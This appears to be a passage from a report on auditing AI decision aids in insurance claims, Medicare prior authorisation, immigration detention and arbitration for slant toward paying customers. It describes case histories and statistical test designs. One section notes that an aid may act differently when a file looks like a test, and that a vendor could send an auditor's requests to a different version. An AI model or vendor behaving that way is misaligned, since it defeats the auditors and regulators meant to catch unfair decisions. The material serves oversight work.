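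Many of the early complaints concerned delays. In February, CMS told Genzeon, the New Jersey vendor, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, and told Zyter, the Arizona vendor, that it had learned no decision letters had gone out. CMS also threatened to withhold payments from Innovaccer if the company missed deadlines for fixing its problems. A hospital association in Washington State reported that procedures used to be completed in about two weeks, but approval alone now took four to eight weeks. Delay can save Medicare money if patients give up, but a vendor gains nothing from it unless a refusal follows.

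Genzeon accepted full responsibility and said it had fixed most causes of its backlog. Zyter blamed a late start and technical problems, which it said hadn't affected its clinical decisions. The released records contain no written replies from Virtix or Innovaccer. Think Global Health reported that the other two vendors, Humata Health and Cohere Health, referred questions about refusal data to CMS.

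The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that Medicare once paid auditors contingency fees, and that refusals resulting from their audits led to a large backlog of appeals. This precedent is a reason to worry about WISeR, but it doesn't show that the new vendors are making wrong decisions. To find out, CMS could give the same requests to a WISeR vendor and to one of its usual contractors, which have no share in the savings. A difference in their decisions could still come from the software or the reviewers' training, so CMS would need to compare several contractors or vary the payment terms.

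CMS plans to run the WISeR pilot until the end of 2031, but Congress could stop it sooner. Hanson reports that a House committee approved a spending bill that would have cut off WISeR's funding, and that a month later, in July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against considering a repeal. The current spending law expires on December 11, 2026, and Congress could use its replacement to end the pilot. The public letters cover only the pilot's first three months, which is too short a time to reveal drift.

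### nH Predict and the distance from a forecast

A deployer can control how closely its staff follow the software without changing the software itself. Whether this happened is a central question in a lawsuit about nH Predict, a program that forecasts how long patients will need care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth, one of the largest American health insurers, bought the program's developer, naviHealth, in 2020, so the vendor and the deployer belong to the same group.

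In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died filed a lawsuit. They allege that UnitedHealth used the program to refuse care in violation of the patients' insurance agreements, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). The health news site STAT had reported that managers set staff a goal of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the forecast, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. For a forecast of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the goal applied to the average of many stays, though, staff could have treated individual patients more flexibly.

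Even a forecast that is right on average can cause unfair refusals if staff treat it as a limit. Suppose patients with a certain injury need 20 days of care on average, but half need 15 days and half need 25. The program can't distinguish between them and forecasts 20 days for everyone. If the insurer stops paying after 20 days, half the patients lose five days of care they need. The other half still go home after 15 days, so the insurer spends nothing extra on them to offset what it saves on the first group.

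UnitedHealth denies that staff use the program in this way. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth division that runs naviHealth, said the program isn't used to make coverage decisions and only helps staff tell families and caregivers what care a patient may need. The spokesperson said coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan (Becker's, *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

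No court has decided who is right. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith (Becker's, *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*). In August 2026 the two sides were still arguing about whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

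The lawsuit could eventually produce unusually good evidence about change over time. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over many of the documents the families had requested. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* reports that UnitedHealth asked for an extension partly because some of the records go back nearly nine years. That is several years before it bought naviHealth. If the records cover both the forecasts and the coverage decisions, an expert could check whether staff began to follow the forecasts more closely after the purchase.

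### Practice Fusion's paid alerts

The strongest evidence that a vendor changed its advice for money comes from software for doctors. Practice Fusion sold electronic health records software that included alerts suggesting how to treat a patient. The company admitted taking nearly $1 million from an opioid maker in return for an alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more opioids.

Drug companies helped design Practice Fusion's alerts and set the criteria for when they appeared, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Practice Fusion to pay $145M settlement, resolves kickback allegations*. The criteria didn't always follow accepted medical standards. The Department of Justice said it expects honesty from a vendor that claims to provide unbiased medical information.

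Practice Fusion agreed in 2020 to pay $145 million, including $26 million to resolve criminal charges under a deferred prosecution agreement, according to FDAnews' *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Settle Opioid Kickback Allegations for $145 Million*. Under such an agreement, prosecutors drop the charges if the company meets certain conditions. Allscripts, which bought Practice Fusion in 2018, said the conduct took place before the purchase, according to KFF Health News' *Health Tech Company Resolves Allegations It Helped Set Up System To Encourage*.

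The case differs from the others because the money came from a drug maker, not from the doctors who used the software or their patients. The alerts favoured the drug maker, and most doctors wouldn't have known it was involved. A swapped-party test that changed only the name of the doctor's practice would have found nothing, because the alerts favoured the same company in every practice. An auditor therefore has to know everyone who pays the vendor, including companies that never use the product.

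The settlement shows what Practice Fusion sold more clearly than how the alerts affected patients. Doctors could ignore the alerts, and measuring the effect of an alert would require comparing prescriptions for similar patients with and without it.

### A detention tool that lost its options

The closest thing to a record of one decision aid changing over several years comes from US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Since about 2013, ICE has used a tool to help decide whether to detain a person, based on their history, such as criminal convictions and family ties. The tool recommends decisions about people who had no part in choosing it, though it is not a commercial product like those used to decide insurance claims.

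The tool originally had four possible outputs, as The Intercept (2020) describes:

- detention without bond
- detention with the possibility of release on bond (a payment that the person forfeits if they fail to appear)
- outright release
- referral to a supervisor

According to data obtained by civil-liberties lawyers, ICE removed the tool's option to recommend bond in 2015 and its option to recommend release in 2017. After that, the tool could only recommend detention without bond or refer the case, however low the person's risk.

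ICE confirmed that it had removed the release option. But its spokesperson said the tool could still make bond recommendations and refer a case to an officer, who might release the person, according to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*. The spokesperson's claim about bond conflicts with the lawyers' data. In ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*, the lawyers also say that ICE changed the tool to automatically rate many people as high-risk, even if they had lived in the country for years.

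Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, were the first researchers to obtain the tool's algorithm. They concluded that political preferences about enforcement drove its recommendations, though ICE presented the recommendations as assessments of danger and flight risk.

The changes to ICE's tool moved it toward what the agency wanted, in steps that outsiders could date afterwards. They don't show commercial pressure, because ICE was following government policy and wasn't trying to save money on claims. The tool changed because someone deliberately removed the bond option, rather than through a gradual shift in training. A deliberate removal is easier to prove than a small change in how an aid weighs evidence, but outsiders learned of this one only years later, after a public records request.

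The New York Civil Liberties Union and the Bronx Defenders, a legal aid group, sued ICE's New York office in 2020. Under a later settlement, people the office arrests have the right to a fair assessment for release, according to Davis Vanguard. That right applies to the decision itself, so it can help people even if the software stays the same.

### The AI arbitrator

Both sides must agree to use the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator, a safeguard that none of these systems has. The association launched it in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. The parties check the software's interpretation of their submissions before a human arbitrator reviews its proposed decision.

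Both sides must agree to use an AI arbitrator, as they must with a human one, and this should discourage favouritism if both know how it tends to decide. But a large builder could learn from dozens of awards how the system treats late payments, while a small subcontractor might be agreeing to it for the first time.

Letting the parties check how the software has interpreted their case should catch some mistakes that a policyholder could not otherwise correct, such as a missed invoice or a wrong date. It won't necessarily show them how much weight the software gives to that invoice. A human arbitrator can also correct an unreasonable decision, but may not notice, when reviewing one case at a time, that close cases are decided for the same kind of party slightly too often.

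The software learned from the association's past awards rather than from one customer's decisions, so it may have picked up habits that construction arbitrators share. If those arbitrators tended to favour the parties most likely to hire them again, matching past awards would not show that the software is neutral.

AAA-ICDR said starting with a narrow set of cases had let it test the system's accuracy, but it published no accuracy or outcome figures with the announcement. It plans to extend the system to other industries, other types of case and larger claims. Construction companies can often negotiate how to resolve a dispute. If the system reaches consumer or employment cases, the association will have to decide whether a clause in a contract that the company wrote counts as the consumer's or employee's consent.

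## Testing the system with controlled cases

Lawsuits and leaked documents have revealed how a few decision aids changed, but usually years afterwards. An auditor with access to the software can find out much sooner by running the same files again with one thing changed, such as the paying customer, the names in the file, the version of the aid or the deployer's settings. Each of these tests detects some kinds of slant and misses others.

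### Swapping the paying party

In a swapped-party test, the auditor runs each case file twice and changes only the customer, keeping the evidence, instructions, model and settings the same. Suppose a policyholder disputes an insurer's refusal to pay for water damage. The system prompt says that the insurer pays for the decision aid in one run and that a policyholders' association pays for it in the other. The auditor repeats both runs several times and averages the results over many files. The slant is the difference between the insurer's win rate when it is the customer and its win rate when the association is.

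Replacing the insurer with a rival insurer detects only loyalty to one company, while replacing it with the association can also detect loyalty to whoever pays.

The published audits closest to this one change other details. Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments, changed one fact at a time, such as the defendant's sex or the level of the court, and had 16 models sentence the 177,100 resulting versions. They left out cases where the changed fact could matter legally, as a defendant's occupation does to a charge of taking bribes. An auditor who replaces the insurer's name throughout a claim file has a similar problem if one insurer's policy covers slow leaks and the other's doesn't.

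The auditor also has to count the cases the aid doesn't decide. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) asked seven models to analyse invented international conflicts, then swapped the aggressor and the target. In 22.3% of the pairs involving real rivals, Qwen3.5-122B rejected one version of the scenario as untrue but not the other. A claims aid could likewise refer a file to a human reviewer only when a particular customer is paying, and a test that excluded referrals would miss this.

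### Telling slant from noise

A language model can change its answer even when the case stays the same. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked three models who should win 500 difficult American appeals. They asked each question 20 times in identical words, with settings meant to make the answers as repeatable as possible. Across the 20 runs, Claude 3.5 named different winners on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%.

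Those models date from 2024, but newer ones still vary. When Suttle and Lillis gave their 20 judge models the facts of a case but no arguments, the models returned their most common answer in 71% to 97% of trials.

Harmless changes in wording add more noise. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had three AI systems choose remedies for 1,000 complaints about American financial companies. Two language models, instructed to keep every fact, had rewritten each complaint in 36 styles, such as that of an older or less educated writer. On average, style hardly mattered. The largest gap between groups in the chance of getting money was about half a percentage point.

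Yet two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. The highest rate was for GPT-5-mini, which awarded money in only 11.4% of cases, so wording made a real difference to people with borderline complaints. Some rewrites had changed a fact by mistake, but decisions differed almost as often when the rewrites passed a factual check.

A swapped-party test needs a baseline with no swap, because rewording a prompt can change the answers by itself. Abboud and colleagues measured this effect by rewording only the first sentence of the prompt. On their 15-point scale of unequal treatment, swapping real rivals added 1.24 points to this baseline. Swapping fictional countries or countries without a recent conflict added 0.57 points, so nearly half of the extra difference may have had nothing to do with the rivalry. For a claims aid, the equivalent controls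 would be a reworded prompt with the same customer and a swap between two invented companies.

The order of the documents can also bias decisions systematically. Suttle and Lillis presented the same arguments in both orders, so a model with no preference for a position would choose the first party half the time. Mistral Small 3.2 chose it 35% of the time. If an insurer's papers always came second, this model would favour the insurer in close cases, whoever was paying. Swapping the names would not reveal this bias, so the auditor has to swap the order as well.

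Consistent preferences for one position are becoming less common in general-purpose models. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found none in the language models from 2026 that it tested as judges, but found them in eight specialised models that choose from a fixed list of answers.

A decision that changes with the order of the options also deserves less trust. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four models compared pairs of answers whose relative quality was known. Their verdicts were right 60–69% of the time when the order made no difference, but only 47–51% of the time, about chance, when it did.

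### Masking the parties' identities

In a masking test, the auditor removes only the names and other identifying details, then compares the decisions with those on the original files. This supplies the neutral baseline that a swap lacks. Suppose the insurer wins 60% of the time when it pays for the aid, 52% when the association pays and 53% when the files don't show who pays. Seven points of the 8-point slant then come from favouring the insurer when it is the customer, and one from favouring the association when it is.

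*Prestige over merit* (2025) describes an experiment of this kind on more than 1,000 economics papers. Language models rated the same papers higher under the names of leading male authors and elite institutions than without names. The paper also describes an audit in which a bias that was faint in the models' final ratings reappeared in the probabilities behind them. An auditor of a claims aid should therefore record any scores or suggested payments as well as the decision. In Priest's study, one system returned a probability for each remedy. In about a quarter of the complaints where its preferred remedy never changed with style, the probability of a payment still varied by more than 10 percentage points.

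Like blind appointment, masking fails if other details in the file still identify the insurer. The auditor could ask the aid to guess the customer, but a wrong guess wouldn't prove that the masking had worked. GPT-4o-mini labelled 96% of Priest's rewritten complaints as written by young people, although half imitated older writers. Its decisions still responded to the style.

Even perfect masking doesn't remove habits that the aid learned from the insurer's past decisions, so the test can't detect them.

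### Re-running a frozen case set

A frozen case set is a fixed collection of files that the auditor runs through every version of the aid, with the same policy terms and settings each time. The auditor measures how many outcomes change and in which direction. Because the files stay the same, the results can't shift just because weaker claims arrive, as ordinary win rates can. The vendor must not see the files, because it could train the aid to do well on them.

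The auditor should run the same version twice before comparing it with a new one. Priest did this with GPT-4o-mini, and 97.2% of the new decisions matched those from an earlier date. The remaining 2.8% were no more or less generous overall. If a new version changed about 3% of outcomes on such a set, equally in both directions, the result would be no different from rerunning the old version.

Old versions can also become unavailable. Gemini 3 Pro was no longer available when Suttle and Lillis wanted to test the effect of order, so they had to repeat the original trials on its successor. An auditor needs either a contractual right to keep using old versions or a large set of repeated decisions made while those versions were available.

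A frozen set can't detect a bias that was there from the start, because every version is compared with the first. Nor can it show why outcomes changed, which was also a limit of the Kleros test. To isolate drift, the auditor can run the swapped-party test on both versions and calculate

drift = slant of the new version − slant of the old version

A shift toward insurers that occurs whoever is paying won't show up in this figure.

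### Comparing the tuned and untuned versions

Another test compares the deployer's tuned version with the vendor's untuned one on the same files. Both versions need the same policy terms, or the test will count a lawful exclusion as bias. The difference in their outputs shows how the deployer's system prompt, fine-tuning and other settings change the results.

To find the cause, the auditor should test the changes separately and together. In this invented example, the deployer has changed both the prompt and the training:

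| | Standard prompt | Deployer's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 60% | 62% |
| Fine-tuned model | 61% | 68% |

The prompt alone raises the insurer's win rate by 2 points and the fine-tuning alone raises it by 1, but together they raise it by 8. An auditor who tested each change only on the standard product would have added the two effects and expected an increase of 3 points.

The test misses any bias that both versions share, including one that the vendor's product acquired because insurers preferred it.

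### What name swaps can't find

Suppose a vendor trains its aid on decisions from many insurers, all of which tend to refuse good claims when a receipt is missing. The aid learns the habit but pays no attention to who its customer is. On 1,000 files, the results could look like this:

| Who decides | Insurer wins |
|---|---|
| Aid, with insurer A as the customer | 70% |
| Aid, with insurer B as the customer | 70% |
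| Aid, with a policyholders' association as the customer | 70% |
| Aid, with all names removed | 70% |
| Previous version of the aid | 70% |
| Vendor's untuned version | 70% |
| Independent human panel | 60% |

The aid passes all four tests, although it finds for insurers 10 points more often than the panel does. A model trained to favour insurers in general will pass any test that only swaps insurers' names, because every name in the test gets the same advantage. Comparing several vendors' aids may not reveal the slant either, because they could all share it, just as a group of arbitrators could.

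*DRAssist* (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern when it tested small language models on disputes over internet domain names. In the worst case, Mistral-7B named the complainant as the stronger party in all but two disputes. Swapping the parties' names would probably not have revealed this pattern, since the model was responding to their roles. Its accuracy didn't look terrible, because complainants had won about two-thirds of the disputes. Even in the best set-up, a Llama model recognised only 31% of the cases that the complainant had lost.

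### Choosing an outside standard

The simplest outside standard is a set of cases with known answers. *InsClaimBench* (2026) contains 3,780 invented car, property and health insurance claims. Experts defined the rules that determine each answer, and a language model wrote the claim files. Four claims experts checked a sample without seeing the answers and agreed with 96.8% of the decisions on whether to pay. Across the full set, six language models got 74% to 80% of these decisions right.

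For an audit of slant, the direction of the mistakes matters more than their number. The insurer's unearned advantage is

(wrongful refusals − wrongful payments) / number of files

An aid that makes 130 wrongful refusals and 30 wrongful payments in 1,000 files is 84% accurate and gives the insurer a 10-point advantage, while one that makes 80 mistakes of each kind is equally accurate but gives the insurer no advantage. Greater accuracy also doesn't guarantee less bias. Hu and colleagues found that models whose sentences were closer to those imposed by real courts tended to show more bias.

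Mistakes can also cancel out across kinds of claim. An aid might refuse too many claims without receipts and pay too many with them, so the overall approval rate looks right. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) deals with this by defining bias as the gap between a model's judgments and human ones within a particular group of cases. It also checks the gap at different levels of the model's confidence.

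The claims in *InsClaimBench* come in families that differ by a few facts, which suggests another test. An auditor could add a fact that should turn a refusal into a payment, then one that should do the reverse, and check whether the aid responds equally well to both. An aid that accounts for a missed deadline but not for a valid excuse would favour the insurer, even if it didn't consistently misapply any single rule.

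Invented files are tidier than real ones. Real policyholders lose documents and contradict themselves, and a bias may appear only when the evidence is incomplete. Using past decisions on real claims avoids this problem, but the insurer's own records may contain the bias the auditor is looking for, and court rulings cover only the few disputes that reach court.

An independent human panel can judge real files if the auditor can afford one. The insurer should not choose or pay the members, and they should not know who the aid's customer is or what the aid decided. If they saw its decision first, they might adopt its bias, as the participants in Glickman and Sharot's experiment did. The members' backgrounds matter too, since people who have spent their careers refusing claims may share the industry's habits.

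### Cases with no agreed answer

When competent people disagree about a claim, there is no correct answer to compare the aid's answer with. *Caveat Lector* (2024) points out that comparing a model's answers with lawyers' is of limited use when each lawyer may understand the law differently.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used hard appeals, ones on which the judges had split two to one. The models agreed with the court only 46% to 54% of the time. A legal expert reviewed pairs of answers in which a model had contradicted itself and found no unsound analysis, because the contradictions came from weighing the arguments differently.

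The models agreed with one another on 70% to 79% of answers, far more often than they agreed with the court. Similar training could explain this, but so could the summaries they read, which may have unintentionally favoured one side. Either way, a panel of language models would be a poor substitute for a panel of people.

Hard cases are still useful, because a swapped-party test doesn't need a correct answer. If the insurer wins a balanced case when it is the customer and loses the same case when the association is the customer, the customer's identity changed the result. These cases may also be the most sensitive, since a small preference can't change the result of an obvious claim.

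An auditor can look for a bias toward insurers in general by comparing the aid's decisions with the panel's votes over many hard cases. If individual members vote for the insurer 52% of the time and the aid finds for it 75% of the time, the aid is much more one-sided than the members. It may only be turning a slight majority into a consistent answer, as the face-recognition network did, but policyholders still lose the extra cases.

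Small differences are harder to interpret. If one qualified panel favours insurers in 48% of hard cases and another does so in 55%, an aid that favours them in 53% is within the range of reasonable disagreement. The auditor should report hard cases separately from clear ones and give the range across panels, because a single "correct" rate would suggest more certainty than there is.

### How many files a test needs

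Suppose an auditor wants to detect a rise in the insurer's win rate from 50% to 53%. By the usual standards, the test should raise a false alarm no more than 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and have an 80% chance (its power) of detecting a real rise of this size. The number of files needed is approximately

*n* = (1.96 × √*V*₀ + 0.842 × √*V*₁)² / *d*²

where *d* is the shift (0.03), and 1.96 and 0.842 are the values from the bell curve for a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. *V*₀ measures the random variation in the comparison if there is no real shift, and *V*₁ measures it if there is.

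If the auditor compares two separate samples of claims, such as last year's and this year's, the average win rate is 51.5% and

*V*₀ = 2 × 0.515 × 0.485 = 0.4996

*V*₁ = 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.53 × 0.47 = 0.4991

so each sample needs about 4,360 cases.

If the auditor runs the same files twice, only the files with different outcomes matter. Suppose 10% of outcomes differ, with 6.5% moving toward the insurer and 3.5% moving away, for a net shift of 3 points. Then

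*V*₀ = 0.10

*V*₁ = 0.10 − 0.03² = 0.0991

and the test needs about 870 files. It needs so many fewer because each file is compared with itself, so differences between strong and weak claims drop out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparisons in general for this reason.

The number of files needed depends on both assumptions. If 20% of outcomes differ instead of 10%, the test needs about 1,740 files. Detecting a 1-point shift when 10% differ takes about 7,850. With only 200 files, the test could reliably detect only shifts of about 6 points or more, so finding no shift would be weak evidence that the aid was neutral. Published legal audits can be even less precise. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) swapped the legal authorities in a case to see whether the verdict changed, and some of its margins of uncertainty spanned 20 points or more.

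The standard way to analyse such results is McNemar's test, which compares the number of changes in each direction. In the Kleros test, ten of the eleven changed outcomes favoured the company. If changes had been equally likely in either direction, a split at least that uneven would have occurred about 1.2% of the time. So 99 files were enough to detect a shift of 9 points, but probably too few to detect a shift of 3 points.

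*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) warns of a mistake that makes audits too small. Several common calculators give the sample size for two separate groups, and users may then multiply it by one minus the correlation to adjust for paired data. In Kotawala's example, this gives 515 cases when the test needs 1,028.

The formula also assumes that the files are independent. If 870 claims all come from the same storm, they may raise the same few questions about the policy and provide much less information than 870 unrelated claims. Running 87 files ten times each isn't equivalent to running 870 unrelated files either, because repetition reduces the noise in each file's result but doesn't show how the aid treats other claims. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains how to choose the number of repeats with a similar formula.

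Testing every new version raises the chance of a false alarm. With 12 unchanged versions and independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The auditor can divide the 5% among the 12 tests, but each test then needs about 1,520 files instead of 870.

### Testing the version that decides real claims

A well-designed test can still be run on the wrong system. The vendor may give the auditor the model without the deployer's prompt, or with settings too expensive for daily use. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) treats the same model with reasoning on and off as two separate configurations, and does the same for one model at two levels of numerical precision. An auditor of a claims aid should also treat each configuration as separate, record the exact version, prompt, settings and review threshold, and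 repeat the test if any of these later change.

The way an auditor reads the model's output can change the result. One quick method is to take the verdict from the probabilities for the model's first word, without letting it write an answer. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) examined 924 comparisons in which the model would not have started with its verdict. The verdict changed with the order of the answers being compared 89.7% of the time under this method, but 47.5% of the time when the model could finish writing. The method usually had little effect on measured accuracy, so an accuracy check would not have exposed the problem.

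The auditor should also check that the test can detect bias. Priest added a documented bank error to some complaints, and all three systems became much more generous, so the small effects of style were not caused by the systems ignoring what they read. For a swapped-party test, the auditor could create a deliberately biased version of the aid by telling it to favour its customer. If the test finds no slant in that version, the test is faulty. This check could catch the kind of silent error that made models look fairer in the replication of the sponsored-flight experiments.

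A harder problem is that an aid may behave differently when a file looks like a test. The clues might include an invented company name, unusually tidy documents, or an insurance aid that supposedly works for policyholders. This can happen without any intent to deceive. In the study of international conflicts, some models rejected scenarios as implausible, and telling them to accept the premise made their treatment of the two countries more equal. A vendor could also recognise the auditor's account and send its requests to a different version of the aid.

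Realistic files and ordinary customer accounts make a test harder to recognise. The auditor can also re-run some real claims through the test system and compare the answers with the decisions the insurer recorded at the time. If the two differ by more than the usual run-to-run variation, the auditor may not have tested the system that decided those claims.

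## Auditing live decisions and choosing the auditor

Controlled tests show how an aid treats files an auditor picked. A policyholder's result also depends on which claims the insurer sends to the aid, which of the aid's drafts the insurer's staff object to, and who gives up after a refusal. An auditor has to study real decisions to measure these effects.

### Sending real claims to two versions

For a few months, a computer could randomly assign each new claim to either the insurer's tuned version or a reference version, such as the vendor's standard product with the same policy terms. On average, both groups would contain the same mix of strong and weak claims and of good and bad arguments. If the insurer wins more often with the tuned version, and the difference is larger than chance would explain, the tuning caused it.

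Only randomly splitting the claims between the reference version and the tuned one can show how their final decisions differ, because a handler can't deal with the same claim twice and forget the first time. Running both versions on every claim needs far fewer claims, but it compares only the first drafts. For example, the first drafts might favour the insurer 60% of the time with the reference version and 62% with the tuned one, while the final decisions favour the insurer 61% and 68% of the time. The tuned version may change its recommendation more often when a handler objects. The handlers shouldn't know which version wrote a draft, or they may object more to the one they distrust.

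Random assignment can't reveal a bias that both versions share. It also gives some people the less fair version. The insurer could reduce this harm by reopening the refused claims after the trial and paying those that the fairer version would have granted.

### Before and after a renewal

If the insurer won't allow a trial, an auditor can use past decisions to see whether results changed when the insurer renewed its contract or the vendor retrained the aid. The vendor's other customers serve as controls:

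estimated effect = (insurer's win rate after − before) − (other customers' win rate after − before)

If the insurer's win rate rises from 70% to 76% while the other customers' rises from 69% to 72%, the estimated effect is 6 minus 3, or 3 percentage points. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that affected all of them equally, such as a stormy winter or a new court ruling, but not the effect of changes at this insurer alone. This is a problem at renewals, because an insurer may revise its policy wording or its staff's targets at the same time. The auditor should also check that the insurer's win rate and the other customers' were moving together before the renewal.

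The subtraction can also hide drift. If an update shifts results by 3 points toward every insurer that uses the aid, the estimated effect is zero.

A vendor that fears losing a contract has the most reason to please the customer before renewal, so a simple before-and-after comparison could even show less favoritism toward the customer afterwards. If many customers' contracts renew in different months, the auditor can line up the results by months before and after renewal. Favoritism that rises before each renewal and fades once the customer has signed would be hard to explain by seasonal changes such as the weather.

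### Asking outsiders to decide again

An independent panel can re-decide a random sample of real claims without seeing the original decisions. This can reveal a bias that all versions and vendors share.

Suppose an insurer refused 7,000 of 10,000 claims and granted 3,000. The panel looks at 200 of each. It would have granted 20 of the refused claims (10%) and refused 6 of the granted ones (3%). Applied to all the claims, those rates give 700 wrongful refusals and 90 wrongful payments, so the insurer's unearned advantage is

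(700 − 90) / 10,000 = 6.1 percentage points

with a margin of error of about 3 points either way. That is enough to show that the advantage exists but not to measure a small change from one year to the next.

Using a panel does not remove the panel's own leanings or fill gaps in the file. If the handler never asked for a missing receipt, the panel may refuse the claim for the same bad reason. The panel also cannot see claims that people never made because they expected a refusal.

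### Counting appeals and reversals

Evidence from appeals takes the least work to gather, because someone has already reviewed the claims a second time. If the appeal body is independent, its decisions don't rely on the insurer's view of what was correct. But this evidence covers only people who appealed.

Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 100 people, 40% of them appeal, and all of those win, so 40 refusals are reversed. The next year it wrongly refuses 150 people, but a longer appeal form cuts the appeal rate to 20%, so only 30 are reversed. The insurer can report a 25% drop in reversals even though wrongful refusals rose by 50%.

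An auditor could learn more by picking a random half of the people who receive a refusal and offering them free help with an appeal. If this half wins more reversals, some people in the other half probably gave up on good claims or argued them badly. The result is still only a minimum count of wrong refusals, since some people won't appeal even with help.

### False alarms

A regulator that tests many customers will find some apparent bias even if there is none. If a vendor has 200 customers and favours none of them, a test at the usual 5% level will still flag about

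200 × 0.05 = 10

of them. About five of these will seem to get decisions in their favour, and the other five decisions against them. Anyone who published the first five names as proof of bias would be accusing five innocent companies.

Suppose the vendor does favour 20 of the 200 customers, and the test has an 80% chance of detecting each one. It will flag about 16 of these and 9 of the other 180, so more than a third of the flags will be wrong. The simplest remedy is to test the flagged customers again on new claims. About 13 of the 16 will be flagged again, but probably none or one of the 9.

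The regulator could instead use a stricter significance level from the start, such as 5% divided by 200. This would make even one false alarm unlikely, but with the same number of claims the test would find only about 4 of the 20 favoured customers. Restoring the 80% chance of finding each one would take about 2.6 times as many claims.

One test of all 200 customers together may be more useful for detecting commercial pressure than 200 separate tests. The regulator could measure the decision aid's slant toward each customer and check whether it rises with the value of the contract. Raw win rates are not a suitable measure, because the biggest customers may also have the strongest cases, as the arbitration records suggest.

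### The records an auditor needs

All these designs depend on records that only the vendor and the deployer have:

- every version of the aid, with the dates of use and a way to run it again
- every system prompt, including the ones the deployer has replaced
- the thresholds that send a case to review, and who asked for each change
- the training data, including who labelled it and which cases someone removed
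- the first draft, any objection from staff and the final decision in each case
- the payment terms, including bonuses, shares of savings and money from third parties

Some past disputes were about just one of these. The Colossus dispute was about the choice of past claims, the EviCore dispute about the threshold, and the Practice Fusion dispute about a payment from a company that wasn't a customer.

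Sales contacts may matter too. California requires disclosure in consumer arbitrations if the arbitration company has solicited business from a party in the previous two years. General advertising and answers to questions about costs don't count, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Code of Civil Procedure* (2025). A similar rule for vendors could reveal what they promised a customer about refusal rates.

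### What California publishes about arbitration

Section 1281.96 of California's Code of Civil Procedure is the disclosure law behind Colvin's study. Voice of San Diego reports that lawmakers hoped it would help plaintiffs' lawyers avoid arbitrators who got repeat work by being friendly to business.

The current wording comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 707* (2019). At least every quarter, an arbitration provider must publish details of each consumer or employment case from the past five years. These include the company's name, how many earlier cases it had with the provider, who won, how much the arbitrator awarded, the arbitrator's name and fee, and the share of the fee each side paid.

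The law doesn't require providers to report whether the arbitrator used AI, which product or version it was, or the reasons for the decision. Researchers can count wins but can't rerun a case or check whether results changed when an arbitrator began using an aid. Adding the product's name and version to the report would at least let them compare results before and after. The five-year window also makes drift harder to study, unless somebody has saved the older reports. The law doesn't apply to an insurer that decides claims itself.

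Many providers have also ignored it. A survey described in Public Citizen's *Report Finds Some Arbitration Providers Not Complying with California Arbitration Reporting Law* found 32 firms apparently offering consumer arbitration in the state. Only 11 published the required information, and only three of those also fully met the rules on format and timing. According to the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2014), researchers had relied on the data in only two studies in ten years, partly because many providers posted plain text files that were useless for analysis. The legislature then required a sortable format but didn't give consumers an express right to sue providers that fail to comply.

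Even complete records may contain too few cases. Resnik, Garlock and Wang found that AT&T, with its millions of customers, faced only about 90 individual arbitration claims a year between 2009 and 2019. If each side wins about half the time, the smallest change between two years that a test would reliably detect is

2.8 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 90) ≈ 0.21

or 21 percentage points. If only three in ten of those claims end in an award, as in the AAA samples, it is about 38 points.

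### The award with invented citations

Courts can set aside an award if an arbitrator relies too heavily on AI, but only if someone notices and challenges it. The Quebec Superior Court did so in April 2026 in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, apparently the first such decision anywhere. A sole arbitrator had dismissed a claim for about 1.2 million Canadian dollars against a public health authority because the claim came too late. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) reports that none of the legal sources cited in the award existed.

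The arbitrator later told a trade journal that the reasoning was his own, and that he had asked a legal AI tool to add authorities and had not checked them. The court nevertheless concluded that he had delegated his decision. It found the invented sources sufficient proof and required no expert evidence. It also said that an award can survive if the AI played only a minor part.

Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* notes that the court listed hidden biases that are difficult to detect among AI's risks, though it didn't have to detect one. An aid that slightly favours one side while citing real cases would leave no obvious trace, and Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could tell that an arbitrator had relied on AI too much. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom* warns that, because arbitration is confidential, misuse may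 never come to light.

California has since gone further than the Quebec court. A law signed in September 2026 forbids arbitrators to delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI (GovBuddy, *SB 574*, 2026). The American Arbitration Association opposed the bill, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Reed Smith interpreted an early draft as ruling out the association's AI arbitrator in cases based in California (*California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators*, 2026).

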